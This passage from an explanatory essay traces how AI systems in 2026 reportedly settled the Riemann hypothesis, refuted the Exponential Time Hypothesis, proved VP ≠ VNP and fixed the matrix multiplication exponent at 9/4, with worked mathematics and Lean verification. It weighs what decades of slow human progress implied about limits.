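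Better structures don't automatically lead to better predictions of how strongly a molecule binds, which drug designers want to know. The best predictions in a 2024 competition had a rank correlation of only 0.42 with the measurements. A program with that score picks the stronger binder of two molecules about 71 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Giving competitors the measured structures did not improve their predictions.

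OpenBind, a British project, aims to measure 500,000 complexes of proteins with small molecules within about five years. If accuracy on unfamiliar molecules rises as the data arrives, a shortage of data was probably holding the methods back. If it doesn't, researchers will have to look for the problem in the methods, as they eventually did with contact prediction.

Newer programs have already improved on AlphaFold 3 in some tests. Tamarind Bio's *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3* reports that ESMFold2 and two other freely available models beat AlphaFold 3 in the company's own comparisons. Tamarind had been sceptical because many earlier claims like this had failed under independent testing. Blind tests carry more weight than Tamarind's comparisons, since the company sells access to such models.

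The latest blind test ended in 2026. CASP (2026) chose its categories after the previous contest had suggested a plateau, and concentrated on antibodies, RNA, drug-like molecules and changing shapes. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026) that a team from Nankai University and the supercomputing centre in Tianjin had come first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. The team's system runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects among the results, which is one way to use the room for improvement visible in 2024.

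Rankings show which team did best, but not how closely its predictions matched the measured structures. Even average scores would be hard to compare with earlier years, because the organisers looked for proteins on which current methods fail. When CASP asked laboratories for targets, it gave them a rule of thumb that a protein is probably too easy if AlphaFold 3 can already model it well. Scores could therefore fall in 2026 even if the methods have improved. To measure progress, the assessors would need to compare new and old programs on the same targets.

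## Did decades without a proof mean that a problem was out of reach?

Anyone who can follow every step of a mathematical proof can check whether its conclusion holds, whereas checking a protein prediction requires measuring the protein. This makes old unsolved problems in mathematics a good test of whether slow progress means that the limit is near. Experts work on these problems for decades with little success, and if a proof is later found, the problem was solvable all along.

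In October and November 2026, AI systems settled three famous problems that had been open for 167, 47 and 27 years. A human expert guided the work on the oldest one. People seem to have contributed little to the other two beyond posing the questions and doing some editing.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians used to rely on each other to check proofs, and errors could survive for years. *Lean* is a programming language that lets a computer check proofs instead. Leonardo de Moura developed it at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that software was correct, according to *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch.

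Anyone writing a proof in Lean has to write out every definition and step. A small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows, by a short list of logical rules, from the axioms or from results the kernel has already accepted. A remark such as "the other case is similar" doesn't pass. Authors rarely start from the axioms, since they can build on Mathlib, a shared library with nearly two million lines, according to Lean's website.

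Readers of a Lean proof have to check that it proves the right theorem, even though they don't have to trust its author. An author could define "prime number" so oddly that a hard statement becomes trivial. The Riemann hypothesis already had a fixed formal statement, which Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before anyone had a proof.

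When a proof arrived on 20 November 2026, volunteers checked it within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how. Experts had already vetted the formal statement, and dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof, so a bug in one checker alone could not have let a false step through.

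The proof was 17 million lines long. Someone who read one line every five seconds for 2,000 hours a year would need about 12 years to finish it.

However, a Lean proof doesn't show that the paper that comes with it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen studied OpenAI's solution of another famous problem, about the flow of fluids, and found that the Lean proof does not follow the written one. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, an issue of a weekly newsletter, summarises their work (Torres, 2026).

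### 167 years of the Riemann hypothesis

There are 78,498 prime numbers below a million, and a standard formula estimates 78,628. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the formula's error never grows much faster than the square root of the number we count up to, and the square root of a million is 1,000. Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859 as a claim about the zeta function, which encodes the primes. This function equals zero at infinitely many points. Under the hypothesis, all of these *zeros* lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood ones.

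For a century mathematicians tried to prove this for as large a share of the zeros as they could. The table follows the history in Claude's *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (2026), whose listed author is Anthropic's AI model.

| Year | Share of zeros proven to lie on the line | Author |
|---|---|---|
| 1942 | More than zero, but tiny | Selberg |
| 1974 | 33.3% | Levinson |
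| 1989 | 40% | Conrey |
| 2020 | 41.7% | Pratt and colleagues |
| August 2026 | 67.2% | Claude |

Returns to effort had fallen steeply by 2020. The share rose by 6.7 percentage points in the 15 years after 1974 and by 1.7 points in the 31 years after 1989, about an eighth of the earlier pace. At the slower pace it would have reached 100 per cent around the year 3100, and a forecaster who expected further slowing might have concluded that it never would.

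The jump in August 2026 came out of a failed attempt at the hypothesis itself. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to take "a real stab" at it. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again. About 60 copies then worked together for a day and a half, with Sumner sending little more than encouragement, and found a way to combine recent papers by four mathematicians with a paper from 2000.

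The paper proves that no argument using only the same information about the zeros as the new method can show that more than 68.2 per cent of them are simple, meaning that they don't coincide with another zero. Anthropic did not expect the techniques to lead to a proof of the full hypothesis, and that August Scientific American reported that the problem was no closer to being solved than a week before.

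That was fair, because the share of zeros was never a good measure of the distance to a proof. Even a share of 100 per cent would have left room for infinitely many zeros off the line. There are infinitely many square numbers, for example, but they make up 10 per cent of the numbers up to 100, 0.1 per cent of those up to a million, and a share that approaches zero as the range grows. The slowing curve showed how far certain methods could go, and the proof used other methods.

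Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his announcement, in which he calls the argument a descendant of one that Sergei Stepanov had used on a simpler analogue of the hypothesis. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that worked in a toy version of the problem, and he guided Claude to the right setting for the real one. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." He dates the final advances to between 6 October and 16 November.

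The human share was therefore large, and larger if we count earlier generations. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's remark that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. As with the archive of protein structures, researchers produced much of what the solution needed during decades of little progress on the main problem.

Few people had concluded from the slow progress that the hypothesis was unprovable, but people did expect a longer wait. According to Mowshowitz, the forecast on the site Metaculus was in the 2040s in July and still about 2035 just before the announcement.

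### A ceiling that people wrote down

The Exponential Time Hypothesis is an even more direct test because it is a forecast of a limit. It concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, which has *n* variables, each true or false, and a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The question is whether some choice of values satisfies every condition. Trying all the choices takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps.

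Computer scientists found faster methods, but the gains shrank. In 1985 the best method took about 1.618<sup>*n*</sup> steps. By 1999 the base had fallen to 1.334 and by 2011 to 1.308, and later work barely changed it. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that every method needs at least 2<sup>*cn*</sup> steps, for some fixed *c* above zero. If they were right, the base could never fall to 1.

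Researchers built a large body of theory on this hypothesis and a stronger version of it. Fortnow wrote in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) that nobody could be completely confident in assumptions like the stronger version. But he thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove such assumptions soon, and that the assumptions therefore pointed to "extreme hardness".

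In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted both versions. Fortnow gives the new running time in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Leaving out constants and a smaller factor, it is 2 to the power

*n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*)

The fraction after *n* takes the place of *c*, and it shrinks towards zero as the puzzle grows. With logarithms to base 2, it is 6/8 = 0.75 when *n* is 2<sup>64</sup>, and 10/32 ≈ 0.31 when *n* is 2<sup>1024</sup>. It eventually falls below any fixed *c*, so the hypothesis is false.

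Those puzzles are enormous, and the real algorithm needs even larger ones. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every possibility whenever there are fewer than 2<sup>131071</sup> variables, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. So although the theoretical limit turned out not to exist, 3-SAT is no easier to solve in practice. The result also gives nothing new for some other well-known hard problems, such as finding the shortest tour through a set of cities.

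Anthropic's AI had found a similar algorithm at about the same time. Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) dates the core idea to 16 October and reports that an internal Claude model worked without human input and needed 14 million tokens of output, roughly ten million words. The company's researchers then helped improve the presentation.

### When the failure was real

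The third problem also asks whether a faster method exists, and this time the answer was no. It starts from two numbers computed from a square table. For a table with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), the *determinant* is *ad* − *bc* and the *permanent* is *ad* + *bc*. For the 3 × 3 table containing the digits 1 to 9 in order, the determinant is 0 and the permanent is 450 (Gil, 2026, *What VP ≠ VNP Means*).

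A table with 20 rows has about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> products to add up. A shortcut for determinants lets a computer find one for a table with thousands of rows, but nobody had a comparable shortcut for permanents. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that if we may only add and multiply, the number of operations needed to compute a permanent must grow faster than any fixed power of *n*, the number of rows. Computer scientists write this as VP ≠ VNP. VP contains the formulas that are easy to compute in this sense, and VNP is a class that includes VP and has the permanent among its hardest members.

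One human approach was to ask how large a determinant must be to express the permanent of an *n* × *n* matrix. In 2004 Thierry Mignon and Nicolas Ressayre proved that it needs at least *n*²/2 rows. Proving Valiant's conjecture would require showing that the number of rows grows faster than *n*³, *n*<sup>100</sup> or any other fixed power of *n*. Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni had meanwhile started a programme to attack the problem with advanced geometry.

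On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-year-old conjecture, and OpenAI released another about four hours later. The two proofs share some ideas but differ at key points, according to a Chinese news report (张, 2026, *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*). Claude found Anthropic's proof, wrote the 70-page paper and translated the argument into about 73,000 lines of Lean, while researchers helped with the presentation (Faisal, 2026, *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*).

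Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) gives the new bound. Up to a constant, computing the permanent takes at least 2 to the power (log *n*)<sup>4/3</sup> operations, which equals *n* to the power (log *n*)<sup>1/3</sup>. The exponent (log *n*)<sup>1/3</sup> eventually exceeds any fixed number, but it grows slowly, reaching 10 only when *n* is 2<sup>1000</sup>, so computing the permanent may take far more operations than the proof guarantees.

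In two of the three cases, rival systems reached the same answer within days or hours of each other. That is unlikely to be luck, though both systems learned from much the same literature and both companies were aiming at famous problems.

For decades, people failed to find a much faster method for 3-SAT or for computing permanents. Such a method turned out to be possible for one problem but not the other, and only a proof could show which, since the records of failure looked alike. Researchers so rarely had such proofs that Gasarch had never thought of anyone proving a limit for matrix multiplication, as he admits in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026). OpenAI showed the same month that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4.

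### Were the proofs long, or just hard to find?

People can fail to find a proof because it is too long for them to write, or because nobody has thought of the right idea. The first Riemann proof suggested that length was the obstacle. Torres reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which is why Alpöge released only the code.

Five days later Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a proof of the same theorems in 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original's length. Rubinstein (2026), who checked the shorter proof on the University of Waterloo's computers, reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that a version laid out for readers takes 300,000 lines. Almost all of the original's length came from the way Claude had written the proof.

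The argument is still long. Rubinstein's own guide for human readers had reached 265 pages by 22 November, and it still rested on thirteen statements that it didn't prove. But groups of mathematicians have produced longer proofs. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups fills more than 10,000 pages in hundreds of articles.

For the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the hard part was clearly finding the idea. OpenAI announced its result on 26 October, and by 28 October Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof, giving up some of the algorithm's speed to make the argument clearer. Experts who could write these proofs in two days, once they knew the main idea, were capable of handling the proof.

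The August result on the zeros also came from a short argument based on published papers. But one of the main ingredients dated only from 2024, so people had not been overlooking the argument for decades.

First proofs by people are often messy too. In the Computational Complexity post *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls giving up on fully understanding the original proof of the PCP theorem, a central result about checking proofs by reading only a few random parts. Irit Dinur later found a much simpler proof. The length of a first proof is a poor guide to the length of the shortest.

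When an idea is hard to find, it helps to be able to fail many times. Claude went through 650 failed approaches to one problem in the first part of a single attempt. A mathematician who spent a career on that many would end it without a result.

### Counting the problems that AI didn't solve

Three successes are weak evidence of how often AI succeeds, because companies seldom announce the problems their AI fails to solve. The best available count comes from OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026, which contained 722 manuscripts solving 372 open problems. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that the AI solved under 10 per cent of the problems it received. If both figures describe the same set of problems, the AI received more than 3,700 and failed to solve more than 3,300.

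Scores are much higher on problems that someone has already solved. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard questions with known answers, written by mathematicians for the research group Epoch AI. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the best score at 94 per cent by September. The benchmark includes only questions that someone has solved, so it can't show how AI would do on a random open question. OpenAI's figure doesn't come from a random sample either, since the company chose the problems.

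This worry applies less to the Riemann hypothesis than to most problems. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's point that people had named it in advance, more often than any other problem, as a warning sign of dangerously capable AI. It also shows that failures go out of date, since Claude's failed attempt came only three months before the proof.

The most famous problem still open is P versus NP, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Suppose we want to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group is easy, but nobody knows how to find one much faster than by trying every group. Most experts believe that P ≠ NP, meaning that some of these problems can't be solved quickly.

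Two leading experts disagree about how near a proof is. Scott Aaronson wrote on his blog in November 2026 that he felt "for the first time ever" that a proof was not far off. The following week, Fortnow advised "don't hold your breath" in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). He argues in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that the problem needs new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own, but he also admits there that in 2022 he did not foresee AI finding his proofs for him within five years.

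After the Riemann proof, the odds on betting markets of an answer before 2028 rose from 5 per cent to more than 50 in a week, which Mowshowitz considers an overreaction. None of these predictions rests on a measurement of how far away the proof is, and fifty-five years of failed attempts haven't provided one.

### Does proof have a ceiling?

In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for ordinary arithmetic, and simple enough for a computer to list, leaves some statements that it can neither prove nor refute. For example, the usual axioms of mathematics don't settle the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets.

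Other statements have proofs that are far too long to use. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no program can decide, for every statement, whether it has a proof. If every provable statement of *n* symbols had a proof of at most 2<sup>*n*</sup> symbols, a program could decide this by checking every text up to that length. So some provable statements need longer proofs, and the same reasoning rules out any other limit that a computer can calculate.

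These limits apply to people and machines alike, and we can't tell from them whether a given conjecture is provable. Until November 2026, nobody could rule out that the Riemann hypothesis had no proof from the usual axioms. The limits also don't set a maximum score, as perfect play does in chess. However many theorems someone has proved, infinitely many remain, and no known result shows that machines must stop near the limit of what people can prove. What a machine can prove in practice depends on how well it searches and how much computation it has. If P ≠ NP, that search can require a very large amount of computation.

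### Solving or understanding?

In September 2026 Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, objected in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* to AI companies using famous problems as benchmarks. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding, and that the race to solve them is harming mathematics.

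The Riemann proof illustrates their point. It arrived as code with no paper, and a computer could confirm it long before anyone could explain it. Torres reports that Aaronson expects it to take years to distil the ideas. The machine has settled the question, but much work remains before people have an explanation they can use. If the task includes providing one, how fast people can learn helps set the limit on how far machines can exceed us, as the passenger's body did in the 100-metre race.

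The medallists' objection doesn't support the inference from slow progress, because nobody has measured how well machines could explain mathematics either. The early signs are mixed. O'Donnell's account made the new 3-SAT algorithm readable within two days, but Rubinstein, working with three AI systems, still had a long list of gaps. Fortnow sees one advantage for readers today, which is that they can ask an AI for help when they get stuck in a proof. Their last resort used to be writing to the author.

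## What does matrix multiplication show, now that its limit is known?

Matrix multiplication is the clearest test of the inference from slow progress, because the human record, the machine result and a proved limit can all be measured on the same scale. A *matrix* is a rectangular table of numbers. To multiply two matrices, we pair each row of the first with each column of the second, multiply the entries in matching positions and add the products. If both matrices have *n* rows and *n* columns, the answer has *n*² entries and each takes *n* multiplications, so the schoolbook method needs *n*³ multiplications.

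The *exponent* of matrix multiplication, written ω (omega), is the smallest power of *n* that methods for multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices can get arbitrarily close to as the matrices grow. The schoolbook method takes about *n*³ steps, so ω is at most 3. It can't be below 2, because just writing down the answer takes *n*² steps. Lower exponents are better, so the true value of ω is the ceiling on performance.

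### Seven multiplications instead of eight

Multiplying a matrix with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*) by one with rows (*e*, *f*) and (*g*, *h*) the usual way takes eight multiplications, two for each entry of the product. The top left entry, for example, is *ae* + *bg*. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to compute the product with seven. The table applies his method to a first matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and a second with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8).

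| Strassen's product | Worked example |
|---|---|
| *M*<sub>1</sub> = (*a* + *d*)(*e* + *h*) | 5 × 13 = 65 |
| *M*<sub>2</sub> = (*c* + *d*)*e* | 7 × 5 = 35 |
| *M*<sub>3</sub> = *a*(*f* − *h*) | 1 × (−2) = −2 |
| *M*<sub>4</sub> = *d*(*g* − *e*) | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| *M*<sub>5</sub> = (*a* + *b*)*h* | 3 × 8 = 24 |
| *M*<sub>6</sub> = (*c* − *a*)(*e* + *f*) | 2 × 11 = 22 |
| *M*<sub>7</sub> = (*b* − *d*)(*g* + *h*) | (−2) × 15 = −30 |

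The top row of the answer is *M*<sub>1</sub> + *M*<sub>4</sub> − *M*<sub>5</sub> + *M*<sub>7</sub> = 19 and *M*<sub>3</sub> + *M*<sub>5</sub> = 22. The bottom row is *M*<sub>2</sub> + *M*<sub>4</sub> = 43 and *M*<sub>1</sub> − *M*<sub>2</sub> + *M*<sub>3</sub> + *M*<sub>6</sub> = 50. The schoolbook method gives the same four numbers.

Saving one multiplication matters because the letters can themselves stand for matrices, as *Using GPT-5 to prove new theorems on matrix multiplication* points out. To multiply two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, we can cut each into four 512 × 512 blocks and multiply the blocks with Strassen's seven products. We multiply those blocks the same way, and after ten rounds of cutting, the blocks are single numbers. This takes 7<sup>10</sup>, or about 282 million, multiplications instead of 8<sup>10</sup>, or about 1.07 billion.

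Each doubling of *n* multiplies the number of steps by 7, so that number grows as *n* to the power log<sub>2</sub> 7, about 2.807. Strassen's method uses extra additions, but adding two matrices takes only *n*² steps, too few to change the exponent.

### Fast progress, then a stall

The table below follows the history in Zadeh (2026), *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization*, and gives years of publication. The last entry, from Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, is the only one for which researchers used an AI system.

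| Year | Author | ω is at most | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Strassen | 2.8074 | 0.1926 |
| 1978 | Pan | 2.796 | 0.011 |
| 1979 | Bini and colleagues | 2.7799 | 0.016 |
| 1981 | Schönhage | 2.522 | 0.258 |
| 1982 | Romani | 2.517 | 0.005 |
| 1982 | Coppersmith and Winograd | 2.4955 | 0.021 |
| 1986 | Strassen | 2.479 | 0.017 |
| 1990 | Coppersmith and Winograd | 2.375477 | 0.104 |
| 2010 | Stothers | 2.37369 | 0.0018 |
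| 2012 | Vassilevska Williams | 2.3729 | 0.0008 |
| 2014 | Le Gall | 2.3728639 | 0.00004 |
| 2021 | Alman and Vassilevska Williams | 2.3728596 | 0.000004 |
| 2023 | Duan, Wu and Zhou | 2.371866 | 0.0010 |
| 2024 | Vassilevska Williams and colleagues | 2.371552 | 0.0003 |
| 2025 | Alman and colleagues | 2.371339 | 0.0002 |
| August 2026 | Dupont and colleagues | 2.371177 | 0.0002 |

Researchers lowered the exponent by 0.43 in the 21 years to 1990 and by 0.004 in the next 35. The small gains were also hard to get. Recent records come from solving a large optimisation problem by computer. Dupont and colleagues raised the number of adjustable quantities in it from about 25,000 to 7 million and lowered the exponent by 0.00016. About three-fifths of that reduction came from better numerical optimisation and the rest from AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for improving programs.

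Progress also stalled early on, with the exponent falling by less than 0.03 between 1969 and 1979. At that pace it would have reached 2.522 around 2073, but Arnold Schönhage reached that figure in 1981. He had found that a method for computing several unrelated matrix products together also gives a bound on ω, and that computing them together can take much less computation than doing them one by one.

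### How the laser method works

All the records from 1986 to August 2026 used the *laser method*, another of Strassen's inventions. It starts with a different calculation that takes less computation than it appears to need, and converts many copies of it into matrix products.

Strassen started with two lists of numbers, *x*<sub>0</sub> to *x*<sub>*q*</sub> and *y*<sub>0</sub> to *y*<sub>*q*</sub>. The task is to compute *x*<sub>0</sub>*y*<sub>*i*</sub> + *x*<sub>*i*</sub>*y*<sub>0</sub> for every *i* from 1 to *q*, which seems to need 2*q* multiplications. But for any number λ,

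(*x*<sub>0</sub> + λ*x*<sub>*i*</sub>)(*y*<sub>0</sub> + λ*y*<sub>*i*</sub>) = *x*<sub>0</sub>*y*<sub>0</sub> + λ(*x*<sub>0</sub>*y*<sub>*i*</sub> + *x*<sub>*i*</sub>*y*<sub>0</sub>) + λ²*x*<sub>*i*</sub>*y*<sub>*i*</sub>

If we subtract *x*<sub>0</sub>*y*<sub>0</sub> and divide by λ, we get the number we want plus an error of λ*x*<sub>*i*</sub>*y*<sub>*i*</sub>, which is small when λ is small. Since *x*<sub>0</sub>*y*<sub>0</sub> is the same for every *i*, *q* + 1 multiplications are enough. A standard technique removes the error without affecting the exponent.

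The task resembles a small matrix product, the row (*x*<sub>0</sub>, *y*<sub>0</sub>) times a matrix with two rows and *q* columns. If it were one, three rearranged copies with *q* = 3 would multiply 6 × 6 matrices using 4³ = 64 multiplications instead of 216. Then 6<sup>ω</sup> could be at most 64, and ω at most 2.3212.

But the row mixes numbers from both lists, whereas in a matrix product each row belongs to a single input. When we combine many copies, the same index labels rows in one part of the calculation and columns in another. Li (2026) reports in *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* that Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd called such indices "schizophrenic". Strassen could not merge the parts into one large matrix product, so he discarded enough of them that the rest no longer overlapped. On average over many copies, this leaves four separate products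 of matrices with *q* rows for every (*q* + 1)³ multiplications. With *q* = 5, four times 5<sup>ω</sup> is at most 216, so ω is at most 2.479, the 1986 record.

Coppersmith and Winograd then used a richer starting calculation and a better way of choosing which parts to keep. For more than the next three decades, every new record came from a finer analysis of the same calculation.

### What the barrier theorems ruled out

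Researchers in this field could prove limits on their methods. In 2014, Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and François Le Gall showed that a broad generalisation of the laser method, applied to Coppersmith and Winograd's calculation, can't give a bound better than 2.3078. The records never reached that limit.

In 2018 Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams studied wider families of methods. One, which they called the *solar method*, can set any of the variables in the starting calculation to zero. Another, the *galactic method*, can also multiply variables by powers of a number that shrinks towards zero, which makes the unwanted terms vanish. They proved that neither method can reach ω = 2 from Coppersmith and Winograd's calculation or several related ones. The *universal method* allows any linear change of variables, with or without a shrinking number. Alman later proved that this method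 cannot give a bound on ω below 2.16805 when it starts from Coppersmith and Winograd's calculation.

Matthias Christandl, Péter Vrana and Jeroen Zuiddam found a limit that applies to any fixed starting calculation. Suppose the calculation takes *r* independent multiplications to carry out but can be used to do only *s*, both averaged over many copies. Converting multiplications into the calculation and back then loses some of them. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) gives the exact result that no bound on ω from this starting point can be below 2 × log *r* / log *s*. If *r* is 100 and *s* is 50, the limit is 2.35.

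### How OpenAI's method got past them

OpenAI released three papers on the matrix multiplication exponent in autumn 2026. The first made a small improvement with the laser method. The second, in late September, reached 2.258, and the third, on 2 October, reached 9/4, or 2.25. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) gives these dates. Zadeh's record of 2.37115924, the last from the old approach, is dated four days after the third paper.

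Li identifies the central new step as a way to merge the overlapping parts that Strassen had to discard. The method first combines them with a second calculation, polynomial multiplication with the high powers cut off. This assigns each part to a different power of the variable, which keeps the parts separate. With *q* parts, 2*q* copies of the overlapping calculation yield *q* copies of the merged matrix product, so each merged product requires two copies. Treating 100 copies as one large calculation still adds only a single factor of 2, which is less than 1 per cent per copy, and the loss per copy approaches zero as the number of copies grows.

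This step alone turns Strassen's 1980s calculation into a bound of 2.3212, the figure that had seemed to depend on a mistake. Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues note in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (2026) that this beats every bound researchers obtained from Coppersmith and Winograd's calculation. So for about 40 years people had a starting point good enough to break the record. They also knew the obstacle, which Coppersmith and Winograd had described in 1990. Li's proof of the merging step is short and uses a lopsided version of the laser method itself.

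The limits on the laser, solar and galactic methods don't apply here, because those methods can only delete or rescale the variables they start with. The polynomial calculation takes little computation because it mixes variables together, and the proof reuses it many times.

The limits of Alman and of Christandl, Vrana and Zuiddam still apply to any single starting calculation. OpenAI's third paper avoids them by using a family of calculations. Multiplying two polynomials with *a* coefficients each takes only 2*a* − 1 multiplications, because we can evaluate both at 2*a* − 1 points, multiply the values at each point and reconstruct the answer. The same calculation can also do at least *a* independent multiplications. Christandl and colleagues' limit is therefore at most 2 × log(2*a* − 1) / log *a*, which is 2.56 for *a* = 10 and 2.20 for *a* = 1,000. This approaches 2 as *a* grows, so the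 limit cannot rule out 9/4.

### Where 9/4 comes from

OpenAI's proof showed that methods with exponents arbitrarily close to 9/4 exist, but did not spell one out. Later in October, Shpilka's *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026) and Pass's *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) gave explicit algorithms.

Pass wants to multiply one polynomial *A* by many others, *P*<sub>1</sub>, *P*<sub>2</sub> and so on. He instead multiplies *A* by *c* differences, each of which is one *P* minus the next *P* shifted by one place. When he adds up the results with suitable shifts, the middle terms cancel, just as (*p* − *q*) + (*q* − *r*) equals *p* − *r*. Only the first and last products remain, at opposite ends of a long row of coefficients. He can then recover the other products in turn from the first one and the products of *A*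 with the differences.

That gives *c* + 1 products for *c* multiplications, but the differences are slightly longer than the original polynomials, which cancels the gain. But the long row has a gap of zeros in the middle. Pass uses the gap for part of one more product, multiplied by a tiny number so that it barely affects the rest, and scales it back up at the end. This extra product doesn't lengthen the differences, so he gets *c* + 2 products from *c* multiplications.

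Repeating the trick in many variables, and exchanging the roles of the two inputs and the output, turns it into a rule like Strassen's for multiplying matrices in blocks. In each round the polynomials get longer by a factor of about 1 + 3/(*c* − 1), and the saving per step is 1 + 2/*c*. The cost grows as the sixth power of the first factor and the number of rows as the fourth power of the second, apart from overheads that become negligible with enough variables and rounds. The exponent is therefore close to

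6 log(1 + 3/(*c* − 1)) / (4 log(1 + 2/*c*))

| *c* | Exponent |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 2.367 |
| 100 | 2.261 |
| 1,000 | 2.2511 |

At *c* = 10 the exponent is already below every record from the laser method. For large *c* the two logarithms are close to 3/*c* and 2/*c*, so the exponent approaches 18/8 = 9/4.

### Why no method can do better

On 22 October Amanov and colleagues proved that no combination of OpenAI's ingredients can give an exponent below 9/4. At that point 9/4 was only a limit on what one method could achieve, as 2.3078 had been in 2014. They said they did not know whether it was also the true value of ω.

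OpenAI's AI proved on 24 November, in a 111-page paper, that ω is exactly 9/4. Earlier lower bounds did not rule out ω = 2. Markus Bläser, for example, had shown that about 2.5*n*² multiplications are necessary. The new theorem implies that multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes at least *n*<sup>9/4</sup>/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions are not counted. Bläser's bound is stronger below about 625 rows, and at *n* = 1,000 the new bound is only slightly higher, at 2.8 million compared with 2.5 million, but it grows as a higher power of *n*.

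Maier outlines the argument, which relies on a different problem, checking whether all the items in a list are different. If some algorithm had an exponent below 9/4, it could repeatedly compress networks that perform this check until they were smaller than a second theorem allows, so no such algorithm exists. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that two outside mathematicians who read the proof noticed something OpenAI had missed, that it also settles an old question about how large circuits for this check must be.

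The Lean proof establishes that programs that add, subtract and multiply have an exponent of 9/4 over every number system in which division is possible. It leaves out programs that also divide, which the written theorem includes, and the factor of 1/2 in the bound for each *n*. Leaving out division hardly matters for the exponent, since Strassen showed in 1973 that removing divisions doesn't change the exponent over infinite number systems. Doğan and colleagues separately formalised their version of the upper bound in Lean.

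### How far off were the forecasts?

In 2025, the exponent was still 0.121 above its limit of 9/4, and the machine closed that gap within weeks. The exponent had fallen by only 0.0041 since 1990, a pace at which reaching 9/4 would have taken about a thousand years. Someone who took that stall as a sign of the limit, and assumed that each further 35-year period would bring half the gain of the one before, would have predicted that the exponent would never fall below 2.367. The improvement still possible was about 29 times as large as that forecast implied.

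This forecast is a reconstruction, and many specialists made the opposite guess, that ω is 2. They had reasons to distrust the stall, including the barrier theorems. But 2 was only the easiest lower bound to prove. Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Inch Closer to Matrix Multiplication Goal* (2021) describes "exponent two" as the fastest anyone could hope for, since just writing down the answer takes that long. Specialists who guessed 2 put the headroom at 0.371, about three times too high. An independent bound is useful for judging headroom only if it is close to what some method can achieve.

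By 2025 people had covered 0.629 of the 0.75 between the schoolbook exponent and the limit, or about 84 per cent. Schönhage's step in 1981 was more than twice as large as the machine's. But the practical effect of the remaining 0.121 grows with the matrix size *n*, so these figures don't by themselves show that the machine gained only a little. If two methods differ only in their exponents, by 0.121, the better one needs about 5 times fewer operations when *n* is a million, and about 29 times fewer when *n* is a trillion.

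At least as measured by the exponent, the machine's lead over humans can't grow beyond the gap between 2.371 and 2.25, however capable later systems become. The lower bound proves that 2.25 is the limit, so this conclusion doesn't depend on a plateau in the record.

### What the exponent leaves out

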